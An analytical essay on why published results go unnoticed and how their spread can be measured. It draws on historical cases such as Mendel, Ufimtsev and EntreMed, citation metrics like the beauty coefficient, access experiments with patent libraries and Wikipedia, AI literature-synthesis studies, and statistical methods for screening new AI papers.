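The right specialists may know about a result and still not act on it. Doctors had reported spiral bacteria in human stomachs since the early twentieth century, but most believed the stomach was too acidic for bacteria to live there. A 1954 study of more than 1,000 stomach biopsies found none, and specialists attributed later sightings to contamination. In 1983 and 1984 Robin Warren and Barry Marshall, working in Perth, Australia, linked the bacteria to stomach inflammation and ulcers. Gastroenterologists heard the claim, but most doubted it. An expert panel of the US National Institutes of Health did not recommend antibiotics for ulcer patients who carried the bacteria until 1994. The obstacle during that last decade was persuasion, so better searching would not have shortened it. An observer can recognise such a case from how specialists discuss the result,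 since those who dismiss a paper show that they know of it.

When a result is ignored because nobody has a use for it, the reason is harder to trace, because nobody argues about the result. The physicist Allan Cormack published two papers, in 1963 and 1964, on how to calculate the inside of an object from X-ray measurements taken through it at many angles. He recalled in his Nobel lecture that there was "virtually no response". Hospitals had no machine that needed the calculation until Godfrey Hounsfield built the first CT scanner, which scanned a patient in 1971. The Austrian mathematician Johann Radon had solved the underlying problem in 1917, but he wrote in German for mathematicians, and Cormack learned of his work only years after publishing his own papers. Radon's result was in a separate speciality, in another language and without a visible use, and removing any one of those obstacles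 might not have been enough to get it noticed.

### Ufimtsev and stealth aircraft

In 1962 a Moscow publisher issued a book by the physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev on how radio waves scatter from objects with edges. The usual method, called physical optics, treats each illuminated spot on a surface as part of an endless flat sheet. That works well in the middle of a panel but badly near its edge, where the electric currents behave differently. Ufimtsev worked out a correction for these currents, and his approach became known as the physical theory of diffraction.

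The US Air Force's Foreign Technology Division translated the book in 1971. In the mid-1970s Denys Overholser, a radar specialist in Lockheed's secretive design group, Skunk Works, read the translation and saw that it could help calculate how visible an aircraft would be to radar. Ben Rich, who ran the group, tells the story in his memoir *Skunk Works* (1994) and calls the book the "Rosetta Stone" of stealth.

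Several other things had to be in place first. American planners wanted an aircraft that radar could not easily detect, because radar-guided missiles had shot down many planes in Vietnam and in the 1973 Arab–Israeli war. Lockheed also needed a computer program to add up the reflections from a complete aircraft. Computers of the time could not handle the calculations for curved surfaces, so the designers built the shape from flat panels, each angled to direct the main reflection away from the radar. Much of the remaining reflection came from the edges, which Ufimtsev's theory could predict. The resulting shape was unstable, and a pilot could control it only with computer assistance. Lockheed's test aircraft, Have Blue, first flew in 1977.

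How much the design owed to Ufimtsev is less certain than Rich's phrase suggests. Rich was writing almost twenty years later and telling a good story about his own company. Lockheed itself chose the flat panels and developed the program that analysed them. Ufimtsev's theory made the predictions more accurate but did not contain a design for an aircraft.

Some Soviet radar researchers must have known about Ufimtsev's discovery, despite the popular story that the Soviets overlooked it. He did the work at a research institute under the Soviet defence ministry, a state publisher printed it, and he later received a USSR State Prize. The authorities are often said to have allowed publication because they saw no significant military value in the theory, which would mean that someone considered it and misjudged it.

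The claim fits Soviet aircraft designers better. Rich reports that Ufimtsev said senior designers had no interest in his theories. They could read Russian, so language does not explain their lack of interest. They may also have had less reason to care, since Soviet forces put great effort into defending their own airspace and relied heavily on missiles for attack. Even an enthusiastic designer would have needed the computing and the flight controls. The book was effectively unknown to many American engineers until it was translated, while Soviet designers were probably held back more by a lack of motive and means. An observer who knew only that the Soviets had built no stealth aircraft could not have told which explanation was right.

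### Was Mendel really unread?

Gregor Mendel is the usual example of a scientist whose discovery went unread. He crossed pea plants in a monastery garden in Brünn, now Brno, and found that traits reappear among the descendants of hybrids in regular ratios, such as three to one. He published the results in 1866 in the journal of the local natural history society. In 1900 Hugo de Vries and Carl Correns published similar results from their own crosses, and biologists soon treated Mendel as the founder of genetics.

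The journal's obscurity explains only part of the delay. The society that published it sent it to more than a hundred institutions, and Mendel mailed copies of his paper to botanists. He also corresponded for several years with Carl Nägeli, a leading botanist in Munich, who knew about the pea experiments but was not convinced by them. Wilhelm Focke mentioned Mendel repeatedly in his 1881 handbook on plant hybrids, and wrote that Mendel believed he had found constant ratios. So some of the specialists best able to judge the work had read it or at least read about it.

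Mendel's pea results went unnoticed partly because his later work seemed to contradict them. He went on to study hawkweeds, which interested the botanist Carl Nägeli, and their hybrids did not behave like those of peas. Nobody knew at the time that hawkweeds often produce seed without fertilisation, so that the offspring are copies of the mother. A reader in 1870 could reasonably have concluded that Mendel's ratios applied to little besides peas.

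Some historians question whether Mendel's 1866 paper contained the discovery that later readers saw in it. Robert Olby argued in "Mendel no Mendelian?" (1979) that Mendel was mainly interested in hybrids and whether they could give rise to new species, not in a general theory of heredity. In the same year, Augustine Brannigan argued that Mendel's contemporaries had understood the paper well enough, as a competent contribution to research on hybrids. On his account, it came to be seen as a neglected masterpiece only in 1900, when de Vries and Correns were competing for credit and it suited Correns to give priority to Mendel.

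Daniel Hartl and Vítězslav Orel argued in a 1992 article that Mendel understood quite well what he had found. Even if they are right, his readers may have seen less in it. By 1900 biologists had watched chromosomes divide and were looking for units of heredity, so Mendel's ratios answered a question that few people had been asking in 1866. Anyone who finds a long-neglected paper should read what its early readers wrote about it before deciding that nobody noticed it. Citation counts over time can show a delay, but not whether the cause was ignorance, disbelief or a change in the question.

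### Can AI systems combine separate literatures?

Language models are trained on papers from many specialities, so they may be well suited to Swanson's task. *GIANTS* (He-Yueya, Singh and colleagues, 2026) divides the task into choosing which earlier papers to combine and working out what follows from them, and tests only the second part. Each model received summaries of two "parent" papers and had to predict the main idea of a later paper that built on both. Gemini 3 Pro then scored the prediction from 1 to 10 for its similarity to the actual idea.

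Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, averaged 4.75, which on this scale means it got roughly the right topic but missed the main contribution. The far larger Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro did about as well. He-Yueya and colleagues then trained the small model on more than 10,000 examples, rewarding it for predictions close to the real ideas. Its scores rose to 34% above those of Gemini 3 Pro, including in fields outside the training data. Practice at combining papers seems to have helped more than size, at least among the models they compared.

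The test is narrower than the problem an observer faces. It supplies the right pair of papers, whereas Swanson had to find the pair among millions of candidates. The two parent papers also need not be isolated from each other, and the later paper cites both. A model loses marks for a sensible idea that differs from the one researchers happened to publish. The scores agree fairly well with human scores (rank correlation 0.76), but that figure comes from 60 predictions and two computer science students.

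Choosing what to combine is the subject of Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *The Alien Space of Science*. They broke 16,068 papers on language models into 273 recurring ideas and considered all 3.35 million combinations of three. One model learned which ideas plausibly go together in a paper (coherence). Another learned from the records of 39,791 authors which combinations some existing group of researchers was in a position to propose (availability). Their method ranks each combination by

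(1 − β) × coherence + β × unavailability,

with both scores put on a common scale. Setting β to zero favours combinations that look like ordinary papers, and setting it to one favours those furthest from what any group works on. They used 0.7 to generate ideas.

This quantifies the first cause in the table. A combination with high coherence and low availability makes sense, but no community has the background to think of it. To test the scores, Artiles and colleagues built everything from data before 2025 and checked which combinations appeared in papers that year. In a set of less than 1% of the candidates, these new combinations turned up at 35.9 times the rate expected by chance. But most of that success came from predicting familiar combinations. For strictly novel ones, giving weight to unavailability raised the rate to only 3.24 times chance. The method finds only ideas that might belong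 together, and someone still has to work out whether they lead to anything true.

### The dispute over Google's AI co-scientist

In the most disputed case of an AI system combining published work, described by Elicit, Google's AI co-scientist proposed a research group's unpublished finding. The group, led by José Penadés and Tiago Costa at Imperial College London, studies short stretches of DNA that move between bacteria inside virus-like shells. The shells need tails to inject the DNA into a new cell, and they take those tails from viruses that infect bacteria. Most such viruses infect only a narrow range of bacteria, yet the group had found the same pieces of DNA in many species. Its experiments showed that the shells can use tails from different viruses, each of which gives access to different bacteria.

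The researchers gave a short description of the problem to the AI co-scientist, a system that uses several copies of Google's Gemini model to propose, criticise and rank hypotheses. After two days, its top-ranked answer matched the researchers' own. When Google announced the system in February 2025, news reports said it had solved the problem in 48 hours and could not have found the answer online because the answer was unpublished.

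New Scientist soon reported that the system had access to much more than those accounts suggested. The material supplied to the AI included a 2023 paper in which the group showed that these pieces of DNA spread by taking tails from viruses. Penadés told the magazine that everything needed was already in print, though in separate places, and that the system had put it together. The 2023 paper lacked the last step because the researchers then assumed that a shell could take a tail only from a virus infecting the same cell. They later discovered that shells could also pick up tails outside the cell.

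Both sides have a point. Nobody had published the hypothesis, so it was new in that sense, and it fit Swanson's definition of undiscovered public knowledge. But the AI did not have to find two unconnected literatures itself, because the researchers had chosen the problem, described what was puzzling about it and supplied a paper containing most of the answer. Artiles and colleagues say that such systems often start from a problem or paper that a person has supplied, and so inherit that person's view of where to look. The AI's advantage may have been only that it did not share the group's assumption about where the tails came from.

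The case is also a single success on a problem whose answer the testers already knew. A fairer test would withhold the 2023 paper, much as Zyskind withheld papers when testing judgments of novelty, and would include problems where experiments had refuted the obvious hypothesis. The claim that the system can find connections itself would be much stronger if it still proposed tails from several viruses using only the older literature.

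## Measuring how far a public result has spread

An observer can rarely count the people who know a published result, and has to work from the traces some of them leave, such as citations, downloads or patents. Each kind of trace comes from one kind of user, and many users leave none.

### What each trace records

| Trace | What it counts | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Citations | Later authors who chose to credit the result | Readers who don't publish, and authors who treat the result as common knowledge |
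| Downloads | Requests for a file | Copies that people pass on or host elsewhere, and whether anyone opened the file |
| Code copies | Public copies of a project on a site such as GitHub | Private copies, and people who rewrote the method from the paper |
| Replications | Groups that reproduced the result and reported it | Private successes and unpublished failures |
| Patents | Inventors who thought their use of the result worth protecting | Trade secrets, uses that nobody can patent, and recent applications that are still confidential |
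| Press coverage | Journalists who thought the result newsworthy | Specialists who knew earlier, and whether readers understood the story |
| Prices | What investors think the result is worth | Results that affect no traded company |

A trace can also overstate how far a result has spread. Authors sometimes copy a reference from someone else's bibliography without reading the paper, and some citations are dismissals, like Focke's mentions of Mendel. Twenty news stories may all derive from one press release. Download counts can err in either direction, since automated systems may download the same software hundreds of times a day, while a company may download a model once and give it to a thousand employees.

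Traces of a result's spread reflect different stages between publication and use. A download shows at most that someone found the file, while a replication shows that someone understood the result well enough to reproduce it. A paper with 5,000 downloads and two replications may therefore be widely known among people who could not use it. The traces also appear at different times. Downloads and code copies can appear within hours, but citations appear only when the citing papers do, and patent applications usually stay confidential for 18 months.

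Someone who reads a paper online, rebuilds the method from its description and uses it privately leaves none of the traces in the table. People with a reason to hide their use are especially likely to leave no trace, so a lack of traces is only weak evidence that nobody is using a result.

Citations can badly undercount use, as they do for Wikipedia. *Science is Shaped by Wikipedia* mentions an estimate that only 0.01% of scientific papers cite Wikipedia, and a 2009 study in which 70% of junior doctors had checked it for medical information in a given week. The two figures describe different groups, so they don't give a ratio of users to citers. But because universities tell students not to cite Wikipedia, and authors see no need to cite a fact they consider generally known, citations would be scarce even if every scientist used it.

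### The beauty coefficient

Citations are still the best long-run record for most research, and they can show when recognition came late. Earlier researchers identified delayed recognition by setting thresholds, such as a minimum number of years with few citations followed by a minimum number of citations. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015) call a paper with delayed recognition a "sleeping beauty". In *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, they replaced the thresholds with a single score, the beauty coefficient.

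The score compares a paper's citations with a straight line from its publication year to its peak year. Let *c*(*t*) be the number of citations the paper receives *t* years after publication, and let *m* be the year with the most citations. The height of the line in year *t* is

*L*(*t*) = *c*(0) + [*c*(*m*) − *c*(0)] × *t*/*m*

and the beauty coefficient is

*B* = the sum, from *t* = 0 to *t* = *m*, of [*L*(*t*) − *c*(*t*)] / max(1, *c*(*t*)).

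Each year adds to *B* the gap between the line and the actual citations, divided by that year's citations. The "max" makes the divisor 1 in years with no citations, which avoids dividing by zero. If the paper peaks in its first year, *B* is zero by definition.

Here are two papers that both peak at eight citations in year 4:

| Year after publication | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
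| Height of the line, both papers | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | |
| First paper's citations | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| First paper's contribution to *B* | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 0 | **12** |
| Second paper's citations | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 20 |
| Second paper's contribution to *B* | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0** |

The first paper scores 12 because nobody cited it until year 4, and the second scores 0 because its citations grew steadily. If the first paper's eight citations had come in year 8 instead, it would have scored 28. A paper whose citations mostly stay above the line gets a negative score. Ke and colleagues also define an "awakening" year, when the citations are furthest from the line. For the first paper this is year 3, just before the jump.

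Ke and colleagues calculated *B* for 22.4 million papers in the Web of Science, a citation database covering most fields, and separately for 384,649 physics papers. The scores are continuous, with no gap between ordinary papers and sleeping beauties. Only about 1% of the papers score above 33, and the thousandth-highest score is about 318. When they randomly reshuffled the citations among the physics papers, keeping each paper's total the same, no paper scored above 30. One real physics paper from 1951 scores 1,722, so chance alone does not explain long delays followed by a burst of citations.

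The highest score in the Web of Science, 11,600, belongs to a 1906 paper on adsorption, the way molecules in a solution stick to a surface. It "awoke" in 2002, and a 1958 paper on making graphite oxide awoke in 2007. About 80% of the top thousand papers received at least three-quarters of their citations from other disciplines. Ke and colleagues cite a 1977 anthropology paper by Wayne Zachary, which researchers mostly ignored for decades before it became a standard test case for software that finds communities in networks.

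A high score shows that citations came late, but people may have known the result all along. The 1935 paper by Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen on whether quantum mechanics is complete ranks 14th on the list, with an awakening year of 1994. Niels Bohr published a reply within months, and physicists argued about the paper for decades. The papers that introduced Fisher's exact test and other standard statistical methods also score highly, although a scientist can learn such a method from a textbook and never cite the original. Citation habits differ between disciplines and have changed over time, and Ke and colleagues warn that this can make scores hard to compare.

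The measure works only in hindsight, because it is calculated from a paper's citation peak. At the end of year 3, the first paper in the table has no citations and a score of 0, the same as a paper that will never be cited. A year later, its score jumps to 12. Ke and colleagues also left out the 12.8 million papers in the database that had no citations, more than a third of the total, which excluded any sleeping beauties that had not yet been cited.

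Identifying sleeping beauties still requires choosing a cut-off, as *Delayed Recognition; the Co-citation Perspective* (2020) points out. Most papers that get little attention at first never get much later. According to *Sleeping Beauties in Medical Research* (2019), a paper with few or no citations in its first five years has about a one in a thousand chance of becoming a sleeping beauty, though that figure depends on the definition used in the study.

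### Making public documents easier to reach

Citation histories can't separate the effect of access from the effect of the result, since an important paper tends to become both easier to find and more heavily used. A better test keeps the content fixed and varies how easily people can get to it.

The US Patent Office did this, without intending an experiment, when it expanded its network of patent libraries. Anyone could read American patents at its headquarters near Washington, but before the internet few other places had both the full documents and tools to search them. By 1975 there were 20 patent libraries, mostly in the Midwest and the East. The office then set out to open at least one in every state, and achieved this in 1997 by designating existing libraries. These had to stock the previous 20 years of patents and train staff to help people search them.

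Furman, Nagler and Watzinger (2021), in *Disclosure and Subsequent Innovation*, compared patenting near 45 of the new patent libraries with patenting near 267 other libraries in the same states. They counted patents by inventors within 15 miles of each library, from five years before the patent library opened to five years after. The comparison libraries already held government documents but did not receive the patent collection.

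Patenting near the new patent libraries rose by 3.2 patents a year per 100,000 people, or about 18%, relative to the comparison areas. Other comparison groups gave estimates of 8% to 20%. The main estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 1.5 patents, so the data are consistent with a true effect anywhere from 1% or 2% to about a third.

Several details suggest that inventors were learning from the documents:

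- The increase was weaker and no longer statistically significant between 15 and 50 miles away, and it disappeared beyond 50 miles. In surveys, the typical user travelled 11 to 20 miles to a patent library.
- It was largest in chemistry, where a patent usually shows the exact molecule. In an earlier survey, inventors estimated that reading patents saved them 25 hours in chemistry but only three in electrical engineering.
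- More than half of it came from patents containing words that earlier US patents had used but local ones had not. Patents with only familiar local words did not increase significantly.

Furman and colleagues also describe one such discovery. By 1980 Pfizer had spent years and a great deal of money testing more than 2,000 compounds in search of a better antibiotic, and was close to giving up. While reviewing documents at the Patent Office, its chemists came across a patent from Pliva, a Yugoslav company, for a molecule with the properties they wanted. They modified the molecule slightly, and Pfizer applied for its own patent within six months after Pliva's was published. The drug became Zithromax, whose annual sales peaked at $2 billion.

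The main weakness of the study is that libraries applied to join the programme. If librarians applied because they expected local industry to grow, patenting might have risen anyway. Furman and colleagues found no sign that patenting trends differed before the patent libraries opened. They also compared areas that already had a patent library with areas that would get one later, and still found an increase of about 13%, but neither check rules the problem out. Patents are also an imperfect measure of invention, since a library could encourage people to patent things they would have invented anyway. This is less likely because library staff could help with searches but not with applications.

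An earlier version of the study, by Furman, Nagler and Watzinger (2018), reported that the increase disappeared once the internet arrived, as one would expect if the benefit came from being near the documents. Distance is no longer the main obstacle, so an observer today can't assume that another copy of a document would have a similar effect.

### Adding known chemistry to Wikipedia

Thompson and Hanley ran an experiment on Wikipedia. They found chemistry topics that were taught in graduate courses but had no Wikipedia article, and paid PhD students to write 43 articles on them. They added a randomly chosen half to Wikipedia, most of them in January 2015, and held back the rest. Everything in the articles was already public, and leading universities were teaching it.

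The researchers could not rely on citations, so they compared the wording of the Wikipedia articles with that of papers from 50 leading chemistry journals. Their measure is higher when two texts share more words, especially rare ones. They used papers from the six months before the upload and from a six-month period that began three months after it.

The papers' wording moved 0.08 percentage points away from that of the withheld articles and 0.04 points towards that of the uploaded ones. The difference, about 0.12 points, is the estimated effect of putting an article on Wikipedia. Thompson and Hanley used simulations to convert this to a share of words, and concluded that an article changed about one in 830 meaningful words in the related papers. The effect appeared in introductions, results and conclusions but not clearly in methods sections. Chemists may have used Wikipedia more to describe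 their work than to plan it. They may also have planned most of the experiments before the articles appeared.

Citations gave a weaker signal. Papers referenced in the uploaded articles received about 21% more citations than those referenced in the withheld ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. Someone looking only at citations could easily have concluded that the articles had no effect.

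Random assignment addresses the main weakness of the patent study, but this experiment has others. There were only 43 articles. Shared wording suggests influence but doesn't prove that anyone used an idea, and the figure of one in 830 depends on the simulations. Wikipedia's editors sent some articles back for rewriting and merged others into existing pages. Thompson and Hanley therefore measured the effect of trying to add an article as first written, which may differ from the effect of the version people read.

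A second round, with 45 articles on econometrics, showed that making an article available does not ensure that many people will read it. The uploaded articles were as easy to open as the chemistry ones, but each received only about 100 views a month, compared with more than 4,400 for chemistry. The estimated effect on wording was smaller and not statistically significant. With so few readers, the experiment could not distinguish a small effect from none.

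Results for subgroups are even less reliable. *New study shows the surprising power of Wikipedia in science* (2017), an early news report, said that the effect was stronger in developing countries, where scientists may have less access to journals. Thompson and Hanley's later draft instead reports the clearest effect in the richest quarter of countries. Its estimate for the poorest quarter is based on only 5,381 comparisons between a Wikipedia article and a paper, compared with 413,810 for the richest.

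### When old news reached the front page

On Sunday 3 May 1998, the New York Times ran a front-page story about two experimental drugs that had made tumours disappear in mice. Shares in EntreMed, the small Maryland company developing them, had closed at $12.06 on Friday. They opened at $85 on Monday and closed at $51.81, up 330% from Friday, which added $509 million to the company's value, according to CNNfn's *EntreMed stock skyrockets* (1998).

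The journal Nature had published the key results more than five months earlier, and newspapers including the Times had covered them then. Huberman and Regev, in *Speculating on a Cure of Cancer*, call the May story a "non-event" for this reason. EntreMed's shares had already risen 28% to $15.25 on 28 November 1997, after the Nature paper, as reported in the Los Angeles Times' *EntreMed Stock Rides Wave of Optimism About 2 Drugs*. By May they had fallen back to about $12. EntreMed's chief financial officer told the newspaper that the second, much larger jump came from greater awareness, not new findings.

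The price stayed above $30 for the next three weeks, and shares in other biotechnology companies rose too. Many investors seem to have learned of the result from the story, although cancer researchers could have read about it in Nature months earlier.

This is a single case, though, with no comparison company that had similar drugs but no front-page story. The May article also added quotes from enthusiastic scientists, including the Nobel laureate James Watson. Investors could reasonably have treated their praise, or the article's front-page placement, as information about the drugs' prospects. Some buyers may have cared little about the drugs and bought because they expected others to buy.

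The price and volume of trading also don't show how many people had learned of the result. Huberman and Regev report that volume was more than 400 times normal. Strickland, in the trade publication BioWorld, reports that 23.5 million shares traded that Monday, when only 12.3 million existed. The average share changed hands almost twice, and a few fast traders could have accounted for much of that. A sharp market reaction to technical news, such as the fall in US chip shares a week after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, shows when investors responded but not how many people already knew.

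### Availability, convenience and prominence

Calling a result public doesn't establish how widely it is known. The three studies suggest distinguishing three quantities. Formal availability means that people are allowed to obtain the result. Convenient access depends on the time, money and skill a particular group needs to get it in a form they can use. Prominence is the chance that members of the group will come across it without looking for it.

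Denver's patent library gave local inventors a much shorter trip to patents they already had the right to read. The front-page story repeated information that investors could have found in November, but it reached people who were not searching for cancer research. Adding an article to Wikipedia makes information both easier to reach and more prominent, so we can't tell from the chemistry experiment which mattered more.

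The distinction is useful for a paper showing that brief retraining removes a model's safeguard. The paper becomes available when its authors post it online, and its method becomes much more convenient to use if someone publishes a working program with simple instructions. The paper may remain obscure among regulators until a newspaper they read mentions it. Someone who tracks only the publication date will miss both later changes.

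For each group, an observer can record where the result is available, how long a typical member would need to obtain and use it, and which newsletters, conferences or news outlets have mentioned it. The observer can easily test the time needed by asking someone from the group to obtain and use the result within a time limit.

### Estimating how many relevant people know

Adding up citations, downloads and code copies doesn't show how many people know a result, because the same person may appear in all three counts and many downloads may be automated. A more useful estimate starts by defining the group and what counts as knowing. Suppose the observer wants to know how many of 2,000 engineers responsible for the security of open-weight models have read the retraining paper. The figures below are invented to show the method.

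The observer first lists the engineers who have left a trace, counting each person once. If 60 have cited the paper and 45 have publicly copied its code, with 15 on both lists, the total is 90. For this to be a reliable minimum number of readers, the observer should drop anyone who might have copied the reference or the code without reading the paper.

The overlap between the lists also allows a rough estimate of how many people the lists missed. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations from animals they catch twice. Of the 60 engineers who cited the paper, 15, or a quarter, also copied the code. If the code list includes a quarter of everyone who has read the paper, the total is 45 ÷ ¼, or 180. In general,

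estimated total = (people on list 1 × people on list 2) / people on both lists.

The formula assumes that being on one list doesn't make a person more likely to be on the other. But people who write about a method are more likely to try its code, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. Engineers who never publish or post anything could not appear on either list, so the estimate leaves them out.

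A survey can reach some of the silent readers. Suppose the observer questions 50 of the 2,000 engineers, chosen at random, and eight have read the paper. That is 16%, or about 320 people in the whole group. A sample of 50 leaves a wide margin of error. The Wilson score interval, a formula for estimating a proportion, gives a 95% range of 8% to 29%, or about 170 to 570 engineers. (E. B. Wilson published the formula in 1927, in a paper that is tenth on Ke and colleagues' list of sleeping beauties.) If three of the 50 have also got the method to work, the 95% range for engineers who can use it is about 40 to 320.

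The observer could then report that at least 90 of the engineers have read the paper, and that the true number is probably between 170 and 570. The estimate of 180 from the two lists falls near the bottom of that range, as expected, because it omits silent readers. If the estimate had been far above 570, the observer would need to check whether the lists included people outside the group or whether the survey had missed the best-informed engineers.

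People who know the subject may be more willing to answer a survey, and some will claim to have read a paper they have only heard of. Including an invented title among several real ones gives an idea of how many do this. Naming the paper also reveals its existence to engineers who hadn't heard of it. If that is a concern, the observer can instead ask an open question, such as which ways of removing a safeguard they know. People who want to hide their knowledge will probably not answer truthfully, so the observer should not assume the range covers them.

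When a survey isn't possible, the upper end of the range should stay high. The lists set a minimum, but without other evidence the only certain maximum is the size of the group. Low download figures lower that maximum only if the observer can account for every place that hosts the paper or the code, which is rarely possible once people have begun to share copies. Any estimate also needs a date, because awareness can spread within days. An estimate on the Friday of how many EntreMed investors knew of the result would have been badly wrong by Monday morning.

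## Spotting important AI publications early

By the time a paper has been widely cited or covered in a newspaper, an observer has lost much of the chance to prepare for its effects. To find it sooner, the observer has to screen new papers as they appear, when there is little evidence of which ones are important.

### How much there is to read

Most AI researchers post their work on arXiv, a server for preprints (papers made public before peer review). It received 9,869 submissions in September 2016 and 20,569 in September 2024. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026), a post on arXiv's blog, reports 40,363 for September 2026 and attributes part of the increase to AI writing and research tools. On 1 October arXiv began limiting each author to two submissions a month. October still set a record of 42,152, according to *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author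 cap* (Times Higher Education, 2026). A paper counts only against the limit of the co-author who uploads it, according to The Insider, a Russian news site, so a large research group can still post many.

These totals include physics, mathematics and other subjects. The artificial intelligence section grew fastest, more than sixfold in two years according to The Insider. Its listing, *Authors and titles for July 2026* (2026), has 4,580 entries. This is only a rough guide to the number of AI papers, because the listing may include papers that belong mainly to other sections, and many AI papers appear only under machine learning, language or computer vision. For planning, 10,000 AI papers a month is a reasonable round number. At two minutes each, one person would need 333 hours, or about two months of full-time work, to look through one month's papers.

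Titles offer little help in spotting important publications. The tenth entry for July is a document from ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, describing its Seed2.0 models. It comes between a paper on how artificial agents develop a language and one on repairing AI-generated workflows. According to RMF24's *Upadek cennego archiwum. Naukowcy tracą kontrolę na rzecz AI?*, a Polish report on the flood of submissions, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard says nobody can go through all the new papers each day without AI tools.

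### What to look for

The observer should first write down what would count as important, to whom and by when. For example, a paper might be important if, within two years, it would change what a regulator should assume about the cost of removing a model's safeguards. Without a definition like this, any paper that later becomes famous will seem to have qualified.

One promising sign is that a method improves predictably with scale, since others can then estimate what a larger version would do before anyone builds it. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives a clear example. OpenAI used the formula

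*L*(*C*) = *aC*<sup>*b*</sup> + *c*

where *L* is the model's loss (its average error in predicting text), *C* is the amount of computing used in training, *b* is a negative number, and *c* is the error that remains however much computing is used. OpenAI fitted the curve to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing. It made its prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any partial results, and the final loss came out very close to it.

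An observer can run a similar test on a new paper by hiding the largest model's result, fitting a curve to the smaller models' results and checking whether it predicts the hidden one. A curve fitted to all the points afterwards is much weaker evidence. Even a good prediction of loss doesn't show which skills a larger model will have.

A large cost reduction matters because it can give many more people access to a capability. The observer should check that the cheaper method produces equally good results and find out which costs the lower figure excludes. Many impressive savings shrink when someone compares the new method with a well-tuned version of the old one.

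Released code lets the observer test a claim directly. Its absence says little, because companies often release no code for their most important systems.

Independent replication is stronger evidence than anything in the original paper, but it takes time. Readers also have to check who did the replication, since a second paper by the original team's collaborators may repeat the same mistakes.

A language model can screen the papers first. It should record each sign of importance separately, with the sentence that supports it, so that a person can check its work without reading the whole paper. Someone then reads the main results of the flagged papers, and a specialist examines the few that still look important or tries to run their code. For each of these papers, the observer should record the date, the probability that it will prove important, and what evidence would raise or lower that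 probability.

The number of important papers such a screen misses is hard to measure. If only a few in 10,000 matter, reading a random hundred of the rejected papers will almost always turn up nothing. Testing the screen on famous old papers is also misleading, because a language model trained after 2020 has learned which papers from 2020 became famous. A fairer test is to screen papers published after the model's training ended and check later which of them mattered.

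### Why most flags are wrong

Suppose that five of the month's 10,000 papers matter. A screen catches four of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

| | Important | Unimportant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 4 | 100 | 104 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 9,895 | 9,896 |
| Total | 5 | 9,995 | 10,000 |

Only 4 of the 104 flagged papers, about 4%, are important. The screen is wrong about just 1% of unimportant papers, but there are so many of them that their errors swamp the real discoveries. If the number of papers doubled and still only five mattered, the share would fall to about 2%. In general, with a share π of important papers, a screen that catches a fraction *s* of them and wrongly flags a fraction *f* of the others will be right about

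*sπ* / [*sπ* + *f*(1 − *π*)]

of the papers it flags.

A flag is still useful, because a flagged paper has a one in 26 chance of mattering, compared with one in 2,000 for papers overall. Those odds justify an hour of reading but not a public warning.

Later evidence can change the estimate. Suppose other researchers replicate half of the important papers within three months, but only 5% of the wrongly flagged ones. Of the 104 flagged papers, they will have replicated two of the four important ones and five of the 100 unimportant ones, so a replicated paper has about a 29% chance of being important. For the other 97, the chance falls to about 2%. The observer can repeat this for each new piece of evidence, provided it isn't a consequence of evidence already counted. For example, ten enthusiastic posts prompted by the same replication add almost nothing to the evidence from the replication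 itself.

These numbers are also why overlooked papers look obvious afterwards. Once one of the four has changed an industry, people go back to it and find the smooth curves, the low cost and the working code. They don't go back to the hundred papers that had the same features but had no such effect. In 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed that knowing an outcome also distorts judgment directly. People who were told how a little-known event ended rated that ending as more likely than others did, even when asked to answer as if they hadn't known. Judging whether someone should have noticed a paper therefore requires looking at what else they could have been reading at the time.

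### Early evidence of predictable scaling

In December 2017, Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu reported in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* that errors fell along a power law as training data grew in machine translation, language modelling, image processing and speech recognition. The exponents, which set how quickly errors fall, ranged from about −0.07 to −0.35, and no theory explained them.

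Language modelling was among the tasks that improved most slowly with more data. With an exponent of −0.07, doubling the data cuts the error by about 5%, and halving the error takes roughly 20,000 times as much data. A reader in 2017 could have taken this as a dependable way to build better language models, or as a sign that building them would be hopelessly expensive.

In January 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, published "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models". They measured how the loss of transformers, the design behind today's language models, depends on model size, the amount of data and the amount of computing. Some of the trends held across more than seven orders of magnitude. Ten times as much computing lowered the loss by about 11%. In May, OpenAI described GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as its predecessor. Its loss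 stayed close to the predicted curve.

Specialists knew about the earlier work. Kaplan and his colleagues cited the Baidu paper, and so did *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021). Andy Jones cited both in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), which found similar regularities in programs that play Hex. These two 2021 papers aren't fully independent of Kaplan's work, since he co-wrote *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* and Jones thanks him for advice. Jonathan Rosenfeld's thesis, *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning* (2021), is better evidence of replication. It found that a common law relates error to model and dataset size, and Rosenfeld and his co-authors had posted the main result in 2019, before Kaplan's paper appeared.

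The work by Hestness and colleagues was probably effectively unknown to most people outside machine learning, although reference lists can't confirm that. But neglect doesn't explain why more laboratories didn't act on it between 2017 and 2020. The work had mostly tested designs older than the transformer, and few groups could afford a test at much larger scale. Many researchers also doubted that a steadily falling loss would produce useful skills. Kaplan's paper then added new practical guidance on how to divide a computing budget between a larger model and more data.

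That advice was wrong. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and concluded that model size and data should grow in equal proportion, whereas Kaplan's paper had favoured much larger models. Their 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, took about as much computing to train as DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter Gopher but outperformed it. An observer who had flagged Kaplan's paper in 2020 would have been right to keep its conclusion that gains were predictable and drop its recommendation on how to get them.

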